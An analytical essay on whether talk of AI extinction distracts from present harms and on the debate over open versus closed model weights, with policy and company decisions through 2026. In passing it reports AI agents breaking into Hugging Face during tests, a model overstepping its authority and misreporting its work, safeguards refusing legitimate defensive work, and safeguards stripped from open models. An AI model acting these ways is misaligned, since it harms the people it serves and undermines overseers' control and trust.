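Calo gives another reason for suspicion. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he writes, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and any business or school that does without it risks falling behind. Governments may likewise decide that they must not let China get there first by investing too little or regulating too much. Calo found it telling that Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement, also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if the rules there became too burdensome.

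Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticises. They say the pause letter relies on OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 rivals people at general tasks, although doing well in a bar examination shows little about how a model would do as a lawyer. The signatories therefore support the company while believing they oppose it.

Fear could also bring in business through regulation. In 2023 Altman suggested that the US government license trusted developers to train AI models. According to The Conversation, Emad Mostaque, whose company published its weights, called such licences "a kinda moat", a barrier that protects established firms from smaller rivals.

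*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, proposes a test of whether industry leaders sincerely fear extinction. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Few did so. But a company may believe in the danger and keep going because it expects a less careful rival to continue, which is the race that Alexander described with Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. The test would therefore work only for leaders who thought that stopping on their own would make them safer.

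The claim that extinction warnings serve as advertising is also distinct from the claim that they distract from present harms. A company might profit from alarming its customers without taking any time away from work on bias, and an unselfish warning could still take up months of a parliament's time.

### How the talk might help to keep models closed

Unlike most critics who make the distraction argument, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss access to model weights. They expected the pause letter to leave models "locked down even more" because, in their view, it overstated both what AI can do and the danger of extinction. Such fears give a company that already prefers secrecy a respectable reason for it. They say fear of disinformation had served the same purpose, since OpenAI cited it as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. Secrecy makes it harder for academics outside the companies to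 study the models, and faults that already hurt people remain. When they wrote, users had gotten nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned that attackers might do more harm through assistants that could read email or operate other software.

In this argument, alarm about extinction does harm by leading companies to withhold what other people need to repair present harms, however much those people care about them. The argument would therefore work even if attention were unlimited. Richards and colleagues argue that limits on open release would make sense if the aim were to prevent an AI that spreads beyond human control, but that the same limits might get in the way of laws meant to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies. Techdirt compares this with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused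 Facebook users' data. The public asked Facebook to guard people's data better, which left Facebook with more control over the data than before.

The prediction has held up only in part. The strongest American models are still closed, but it's hard to tell how much fear of extinction added to the commercial reasons for that. Meanwhile, open models such as Kimi K3 have come close to the American frontier. Academics may still get special access to a closed model, but only if the developer agrees, which is a problem for those who hope to publish findings that would embarrass the developer.

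### The argument, premise by premise

Most of these texts are short opinion pieces, and their writers seldom spell out every step. Swoboda and colleagues tried to do it for them, in a paper now published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Readers can judge the reasoning for themselves, but the institute has an interest in the result, and this matters most in the choice of examples. They call their version a plausible reconstruction and don't claim that any one critic holds all of it:

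1. Talk of existential risk has four effects.
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may be developed in future.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
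3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More investment might also pay for work on present problems. These points seriously weaken the claim that talk of extinction serves as advertising. The rest of the distraction argument doesn't depend on that claim, because talk of extinction could distract legislators even if it didn't attract investors.

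They reply that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement as well as executives. Company leaders had influence over policy long before anyone feared superintelligence, and those in the tobacco and energy industries used theirs to play down risks. If anything, they argue, a wider range of dangers strengthens the case for regulating companies now. A defender of the distraction objection can accept this history and still say that talk of extinction made matters worse. Once extinction is on the agenda, an executive who already had access to ministers because of his wealth may also get it as an expert. Counting signatures on a public statement doesn't test that claim, because anyone can sign one.

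Swoboda and colleagues see little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks, so it seemed to want less talk about any kind of danger. They add that frightening the public would be a risky way to escape regulation. But the Google case shows only that companies respond to harms that embarrass them. Calo was writing mostly about harms that are easier to ignore, such as lost jobs and energy use, and a company may be glad when discussion moves away from those. Swoboda and colleagues allow that some distraction could follow if companies talked abstractly about systems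 that don't yet exist and openly played down current harms.

Their evidence on legislators comes mostly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud. A defender of the distraction argument could answer that the vetoed bill took up months of the legislature's time. Two or three illustrative cases can't show whether other bills suffered as a result, which would require looking at the wider legislative record.

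Swoboda and colleagues then dispute the linking premise. Even if all four effects were real, they argue, one cause does not always lose the attention and money that another gains. Worry about extinction may lead people to think about many kinds of AI risk. They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics, judging by internet searches, had grown or held steady, and that organisations in the field had continued to receive funding. But they concede "some" distraction. Someone worried about today's systems might work on removing biased and abusive material from training data, which someone worried about a future superintelligence might think a waste of time.

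Defenders of the distraction argument have two good replies. The first is that steady interest in present harms does not rule out distraction. If public concern about AI rose sharply after ChatGPT, concern about bias might have risen further had nobody mentioned extinction. Grunewald's findings are evidence against a decline in attention to present harms, but they don't show whether that attention would otherwise have grown faster.

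The other reply is that the harm occurs in institutions and may never show up in public opinion. A person can read about deepfakes and extinction in the same newspaper, but a two-day summit has limited hours and a funding round has a limited number of grants. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. They think this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits deal with global warming and leave habitat loss aside. But a climate summit is about warming by definition, whereas somebody had to decide that a summit on AI safety should be mainly about catastrophe. The critics object to that decision and to the people who made it.

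The reconstruction also leaves out one of the critics' main complaints, which concerns how research money is divided between existential risk and present harms. The four effects include investment in AI companies but not this division, although Swoboda and colleagues touch on it when they mention that ethics organisations kept their funding. Later versions of the distraction argument give it much more weight.

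### Summits, grants and staff

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and ten colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that scholars have studied and the risks that governments discuss. They blame the British summit and the Hiroshima process, a series of G7 talks on AI, for concentrating on speculative disasters and a narrow, technical idea of safety.

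To show what those meetings overlooked, they collected 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models. They found 64 by following citations from a core set and 114 by searching databases, with 11 turning up both ways. They read the abstracts and sorted the papers into 14 categories of harm, which they grouped by whether the harm falls on individuals, society or the living environment. Bias and discrimination had received a substantial share of the research and overdependence on AI systems less, though they warn that this doesn't make overdependence less important.

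The review is good evidence that a large body of research existed for officials to consult. It is weaker evidence of how common or severe the harms are, because the team used the papers only to show the range of concerns, and many had not been peer reviewed. The search was limited to English, and the database part stopped at July 2023. The gap is a judgement, since the team did not measure how many hours the summit or the G7 talks gave to each subject. The 167 papers also suggest that researchers had not lost interest in present harms, at least up to the time when talk of extinction was just becoming prominent.

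Müller and Spielkamp go further in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper written after August 2025 for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and name some of the funders and people involved. They say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and to the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. They accept that work on near dangers and work on distant ones could in principle inform each other. But they argue that this becomes impossible once one side multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by nearly endless future generations, because no harm to living people can outweigh the result. They therefore think it is pointless to ask someone who reasons this way to care about both.

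That is a good answer to "why not both?" when the other person is a longtermist of this kind, but plenty of people who fear AI disasters are not. Amodei's worry about engineered disease, for example, is about attacks that could kill people alive today, and it doesn't depend on estimates of how many people will be born in the future.

Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed to AI safety research. They give no figure for research on present harms, so it is unclear whether the funding came at that research's expense. A donor concerned about extinction might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics. Müller and Spielkamp also looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found many openings for work on speculative scenarios and fewer for research on effects on society.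 They describe this as a qualitative inspection, and they accept that the companies were right to prioritise tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

Müller and Spielkamp's most specific example concerns the US Senate. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of forums in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp call this a direct channel of influence. The example shows that a foundation worried about existential risk helped staff an office that became important to AI law, but they don't say what Katz advised or name any measure against bias or fraud that the senators dropped as a result.

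## The case for open release even if the risk is real

Someone can reject the distraction argument and still want powerful models published. Many defenders of open weights accept that AI could do enormous damage. Some want evidence that a release adds to the danger before a government restricts it. Others fear what a few companies or states would do if only they had the strongest models. A smaller number expect a superintelligent AI to threaten humanity, but think open models have little to do with that threat.

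### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the most careful version of the demand for evidence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask about marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older tools such as web search. A model that explains some piece of biology adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it too.

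They propose six steps, adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes an email tailored to one victim, is a convenient threat to take through them:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed. A lone fraudster who uses a downloaded model to imitate a victim's supplier is a different threat from a state-run campaign.
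2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters wrote such emails before language models existed, and the damage they already do is the baseline.
3. List the existing defences. Spam filters remove many of the messages, and the law punishes some of the senders.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that filters can catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, so fluent text alone may add little. The analyst should also check whether a closed model would refuse to write the email, since its safeguards can fail.
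5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Email providers might use the same models to build better detectors.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analyst might be assuming, for example, that filters will cope when one fraudster can send thousands of tailored emails a day.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. A 2023 study of spear phishing by Hazell, for instance, did not cover existing defences, evidence of marginal risk or its own uncertainties. They conclude that none of the six is enough by itself to show that open models make society less safe, but not that the studies were wrong.

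They also assessed two threats themselves and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for security holes in software to be low, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent to be considerable, because anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and then share the tuned model with people who have no technical skill. Even so, they did not recommend withholding image generators in general. Many already ran on a phone or laptop, so the team thought it more practical to act against the versions tuned to make such images and against the spread of the images.

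The low rating for hacking is out of date, and anyone who cites the 2024 rating today needs to redo the analysis. The rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They were not an open model, but the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that month that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber skills, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

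Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they set aside AI takeover as speculative. A low marginal risk of phishing therefore does not address the fear of losing control of AI.

The choice of baseline also matters. If each new open model is slightly more useful to attackers than the last, a developer could justify every release on the grounds that it adds little to what is already available, even though the tenth might give attackers far more than they had before the first. An analyst can avoid this by comparing every release with the same fixed starting point, which the method permits but does not require.

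Weak evidence that a release adds risk also doesn't show that the added risk is small. A mistaken release is tolerable when the threat is more phishing but much less so when it is a pandemic, so it makes sense to require less proof of danger as the possible harm grows.

### American policy since 2024

The US government adopted the same standard in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a study of open models, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) after collecting 332 public comments. The agency considered restricting weights and promoting openness, but chose to monitor the field while building up the ability to intervene. It advised against restrictions "at this time", judging the evidence insufficient either to justify them or to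 rule them out in future.

In the meantime, NTIA wanted the government to support research, compel audits where appropriate, and measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. It also wanted the government to define thresholds for concern and be ready to restrict access if a model crossed them.

The agency acknowledged that the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also warned that, unless monitoring improved, evidence that a model had a dangerous ability might appear only after its release.

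The Trump administration has so far followed the advice not to restrict open models, though some officials wanted to. They considered putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped these plans, according to Axios reporting that PPC Land summarises. One unnamed source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Anthropic says it has never advocated one.

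The government has done less well at monitoring. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain models during the 30 days before release. But the testing framework that the White House showed companies on 4 August exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). China's state news agency, citing American media, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) that developers are to submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Submission is voluntary, and officials may add open models later if those improve sharply. In October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

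This exemption is odd for anyone who wants decisions to follow the evidence, because officials would test the models that developers can withdraw but not open models, which nobody can withdraw. The exemption matters less if closed models always acquire dangerous abilities first, because officials could then learn from testing them, some months ahead, what open models would soon be able to do.

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill exempts open models because nobody could build a kill switch for them. He argues that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and stop catastrophic misuse.

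On 24 November 2026, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Congress may take a different view. Democrats won both houses that month but had not yet decided how to handle AI when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the results.

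### Who controls a closed model

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which now has 1,821 signatures, calls for openness to be "a global priority", the phrase the Center for AI Safety had used about preventing extinction. The signatories accept that criminals can abuse open models, but say the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight private control can protect society. They also fear that hasty regulation would concentrate power.

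Some signatories had a commercial interest in openness, such as Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights, while others had no such interest, such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, known for their research on bias. Blake Richards, who has argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, also signed, as did nine of the 25 people who later wrote the paper on marginal risk. Those nine had publicly favoured openness before they assessed the evidence, which is a reason to check their ratings but not to dismiss them.

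Kapoor and colleagues explain how closed models could concentrate power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do. As more people get their information through a few models, those decisions affect the public much as social media platforms' policies do. When the weights are open, other people can set different rules. Separate models also have different faults, so they are less likely to all fail at once. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws were so serious because much of the world relied on chips from Intel and ARM, and an economy that ran on two or three AI models could fail in a similar way.

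According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in summer 2026, after the White House flagged a security vulnerability whose severity Anthropic disputed. Downloaded copies of an open model would have kept working. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* defends open weights partly because they stop one government from switching off another country's AI overnight. Supporters of closed models could draw the opposite lesson, since officials who believed a model was unsafe were able to stop it.

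In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries more about states than companies. Governments took control of tanks, missiles and supercomputers, and he expects them to do the same with the most capable AI. He considers the security risks real, and thinks that without intervention, models on ordinary people's computers will eventually pose the dangers that frontier models pose today. But he fears that governments will respond by giving the strongest systems to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", who may never give them up. He wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it.

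If such a concentration of power were permanent, it could itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which includes an inescapable dystopia. Someone who cared only about existential risk could therefore favour open weights if they thought lasting tyranny more likely than a disaster caused by a released model. Alexander replied in 2015 that a monopoly would be far less bad than extinction, which may be true of a company's monopoly but is less obviously true of a permanent dictatorship.

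Open weights may not spread power very far, though. Kapoor and colleagues say they are unlikely to reduce a few firms' control of specialised chips. People who download a model also depend on its developer to publish the next one, since few could afford to train it themselves. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open models now come from China. A country that adopts them depends less on American companies but relies on Chinese ones for improvements.

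### The letter of July 2026

Mozilla also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 24 July 2026 letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. Its case is mostly economic. The signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

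Supporters of open release grant that it carries safety risks, but reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in open models and develop safeguards for them. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders don't see, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

The open-weights letter gained signatories quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* counted 25 companies on the day of publication, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model. PPC Land reported 77 signatories in its article on Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Hindustan Times reported nearly 150 on 29 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 on 2 August. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, reported more than 270 the next day.

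At first, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that they had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios. Signing was a small concession for OpenAI and Google, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

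The leading signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia can sell chips to more customers if thousands of companies run their own models than if a handful of laboratories run everyone's. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give models away and undercut rivals that sell theirs. Microsoft, which organised the letter according to Willison, rents out computers on which customers run open models. Anthropic has the opposite interest, and Hindustan Times adds that Anthropic's preferred remedies, such as chip controls and mandatory tests, favour companies that already own the most computing power. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. Nvidia would profit from open models whether or not they helped defenders, so the claim that they help defenders needs separate evidence.

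There is some evidence that closed models can leave defenders without the help they need. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, Claude Opus and Fable refused to help with the reverse engineering because their safeguards mistook it for an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of the work, according to CBS News. The programmer who writes as antirez says that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss bugs they could otherwise find unless an AI company admits them to a special access programme, while people with the right connections use the best cyber models.

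Both examples show that defenders need capable models that don't refuse to help them, but closed developers could provide those by giving verified defenders versions with fewer restrictions. That would have solved Hugging Face's problem, but it wouldn't help the volunteers antirez has in mind, who can't get access to such programmes. The argument about defenders is much stronger for software, where someone who finds a vulnerability can fix it, than for biology, where vaccination is slow, as Amodei notes.

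Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that keeping a model closed gives its developer little control over criminals. A company can cut off only its own customers, and he says the people Amodei fears "were never customers". That is too strong, since Anthropic banned accounts in 2026 for activity that could have supported biological weapons. His better point is that about two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and that most companies publishing near-frontier weights are outside the US government's reach. Someone Anthropic bans can download one of those models instead, though they lose whatever abilities the open model lacks.

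Researchers may well invent better safeguards by studying open weights, but they can't make an attacker use them. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) argues that built-in safeguards offer little or no defence in open models, because many developers include few and users can fine-tune them away. The researcher Stephen Casper uses the example of child sexual abuse imagery in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, has found that offenders prefer open models because they run offline, where nobody can moderate them.

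Hedlin accepts that users can easily remove safeguards, and still wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority because he thinks it will otherwise leave the field to China. But if users can remove safeguards, a safer open model has to lack dangerous abilities altogether, and someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each developer now makes that decision alone, without shared standards.

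### Fearing AI and leaving open models alone

Scott Alexander has political reasons for waiting for a first small attack, in addition to the lead that closed frontier models have over open ones. In his August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public resents any sacrifice to prepare for a disaster, then demands drastic action at the first sign of one. He thinks campaigners should save their limited influence for dangers that would come without warning, such as an AI takeover. He expects criminals' first large hacks with open models to serve as a warning and lead governments to act. The coalition for open weights is also strong, and he believes AI safety advocates would lose both a fight with it and much goodwill.

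He adds that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, although some defenders of open weights suspect them of wanting a ban. Alexander would support otherwise good policies that happened to damage open models, as long as their backers admitted the damage. He also values open weights, because he thinks they are the only way for people to fully own the AI they depend on. Without them, he thinks, people would have fewer and harder ways to keep some independence from AI companies.

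The main trouble with openly releasing models that trail the frontier is that they can still be dangerous. If open models lag by six months, attackers get each new ability six months late and then keep it. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that a model that could help someone make a biological weapon today will be just as dangerous in 2035, when its safeguards will probably be trivial to break. Old hacking abilities may lose their value as people repair the software they target, but most people would be as vulnerable to a new virus in 2035 as they are now.

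Alexander has a partial answer. He expects AI to make biological attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, so a small one would come early. He also thinks hacking alone would alarm the public. His plan works if the hacking scare comes before any open model can help much with biology, but not if one model gains both abilities at once.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November, argues that AI safety campaigners should aim at something else. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, and says so at the top. On this view the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems until one of them is beyond anyone's control. Current open models are not intelligent enough to start this, and can't work on their own for long enough. Smaller laboratories could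 not use them for it either, because the research needs enormous computing power. The models that leading companies use internally are far ahead, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. (Hedlin says it is narrowing, but he compares open models with the closed ones on sale.) The remedy danielms wants is a law that stops frontier development, and the post points to a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

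This is a good argument about loss of control, and it fits the Hugging Face break-in, which started in OpenAI's own tests. It applies much less to misuse, which doesn't require a self-improving machine. If such a law stopped the leading laboratories, the makers of open models could catch up within a year or so, and the law would then have to stop them from training their next model too. It would not need to forbid them to publish the models they already had.

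Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, wants to slow frontier AI development by requiring openness. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for the industry to pace its development, Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asked him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offered to the public. Gold says this would slow development at a real cost to Anthropic. A company that has to give away each product earns less from it and has less reason to build the next. But Gold would exempt models used only internally, so a company could keep its best model for itself, which is the concentration of power that other advocates of openness fear. If it did sell the model, anyone with enough hardware could strip out the safeguards on the day of release, and defenders would lose the six months that Alexander is counting on.

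## The reasons companies have given for withholding models

Gold's proposal treats private weights as a way for companies to make money, but the companies have usually given other reasons in public. If they withheld models mainly out of fear of extinction, or used that fear as a cover for commercial motives, they ought to mention it when they announce that they are withholding a model.

### Eight decisions

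| Date | What the company withheld | Reason it gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI: the full GPT-2, its training data and training code | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Larger versions in May and August; the full model in November |
| March 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4's size, design, training data and methods | Competition and safety | Paid access only; open models later overtook it |
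| July 2025 | OpenAI: the weights of a planned open model, pending tests | "High-risk areas"; nobody can recall weights | Publication in August 2025 |
| April 2026 | Meta: the weights of Muse Spark | General remarks in 2025 about superintelligence and competitors | Open weights for another model, Muse Glimmer, in August |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, except for chosen organisations | Cyberattacks; in later statements also dangerous weapons | More partners, then general sale of similar models with safeguards |
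| August 2026 | Z.ai: the weights of GLM-5.3, for two weeks | Skill at finding and exploiting security flaws | Public weights |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, except for testers | Cyberattacks by users or by the model itself | General release without those functions |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

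No company gave human extinction as its reason in any of these cases. The concern with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 and Astra's cyber functions was misuse that could do very large harm. Only GPT-2 was withheld over ordinary misuse such as spam. Competition was a reason for GPT-4 and for Meta's models, both times alongside safety. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of the model's own behaviour, and in the July 2025 case it did not name a particular harm. Sorting the cases this way takes some judgement. For example, Z.ai did not estimate the damage GLM-5.3 might do, but the model is grouped with the very large harms because one that finds serious flaws in widely used software could do a great deal of damage.

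Extinction is missing from the list of reasons, but that is only weak evidence that companies don't fear it. OpenAI never suggested that GPT-2 could help cause extinction, and a company worried about a later model would still give lesser reasons for withholding its current ones. The omission is evidence against the idea that companies use extinction as a pretext for closing particular models. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the alarm of 2023 to leave models more locked down, but the companies that restricted models in 2026 mostly cited hacking.

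### Spam, then competition

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld a model that could continue a passage with paragraphs that often read like human writing, and published only a much smaller version. Its reason was the risk of malicious use, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four examples: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. The company knew that some other researchers could reproduce the full model, but it wanted to give the field more time to discuss how to publish such systems. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

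In May OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters, the individual weights in a model, and gave larger versions to partners working on AI and security. It considered how easily people could get coherent text out of the model, how soon others would build an equivalent, and what misuse had appeared when it chose that size. It published a version with 774 million parameters in August and planned to publish the complete model, with 1.5 billion, within a few months unless its partners' findings or malicious use led it to reconsider. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already published and knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. It published the complete model in November.

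OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 because it was worried about false news and spam, which are among the present harms that critics of extinction talk want people to focus on. The best-known early case of withholding therefore had little to do with extinction, although OpenAI did say that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. Its concerns also don't appear to have been a commercial pretext. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to protect at the time, though it set up a profit-making arm the following month, and it released the full model within nine months.

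It is harder to say whether the delay prevented anything. The company that had made the decision searched for misuse itself, and only in the smaller versions over a few months. The lack of misuse might mean that the fears were exaggerated, or that spammers did not yet find the model worth the trouble.

In the GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change as models became more able to do harm. His comment is rare evidence of how a company ranked its reasons, and it shows that a safety reason can be sincere without being the main one. OpenAI was withholding both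 technical details that would have helped rivals build a similar model and weights that criminals could have used.

Meta had the opposite policy until 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in July 2024 that publishing the weights of its Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. On a call with investors the same day, he wondered whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors. Meta released Muse Spark without its weights in April 2026 and published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August.

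Zuckerberg's mention of superintelligence is the closest any company on the list came to citing existential risk. He was talking about future systems, nine months before Muse Spark came out, so the remark cannot establish why Meta closed that model. The later release of Glimmer suggests Meta now decides model by model, as OpenAI and Google do.

OpenAI's delay of its own open model is a better test of the concern about weights, because the company had already promised to publish them. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman's explanation that the company needed more safety tests and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Defenders of closed models make the same argument, but OpenAI published the model less than a month later, in August 2025, once it was satisfied with its tests.

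### Hacking, and models that overstep

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to offer it to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company believed that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the limited release as a head start for defenders. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

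Anthropic has since narrowed what it withholds. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company built its Claude Fable models to offer similar abilities to everyone, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but vetted security teams and life scientists get Mythos, which has fewer blocks. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Besides cyberattacks, the company now also cites dangerous weapons as a reason for its restrictions.

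Neither document explains why Anthropic keeps the weights private. The company does that with all its Claude models, so the danger of hacking explains only why it limited access more than usual. Amodei makes the argument about weights in his July essay, so the public has to connect that argument to the limits on access. OpenAI's statements about Astra have the same gap.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese company that normally publishes its weights, said on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners would get early access. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release. The delay could help defenders find and repair flaws, but it could not make the published model any less capable.

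Z.ai partly created the danger itself by training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities through practice. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, was more than double the previous version's. The weights are now public, and users downloaded them about 410,000 times in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another article in The Batch, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limit with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking tools.

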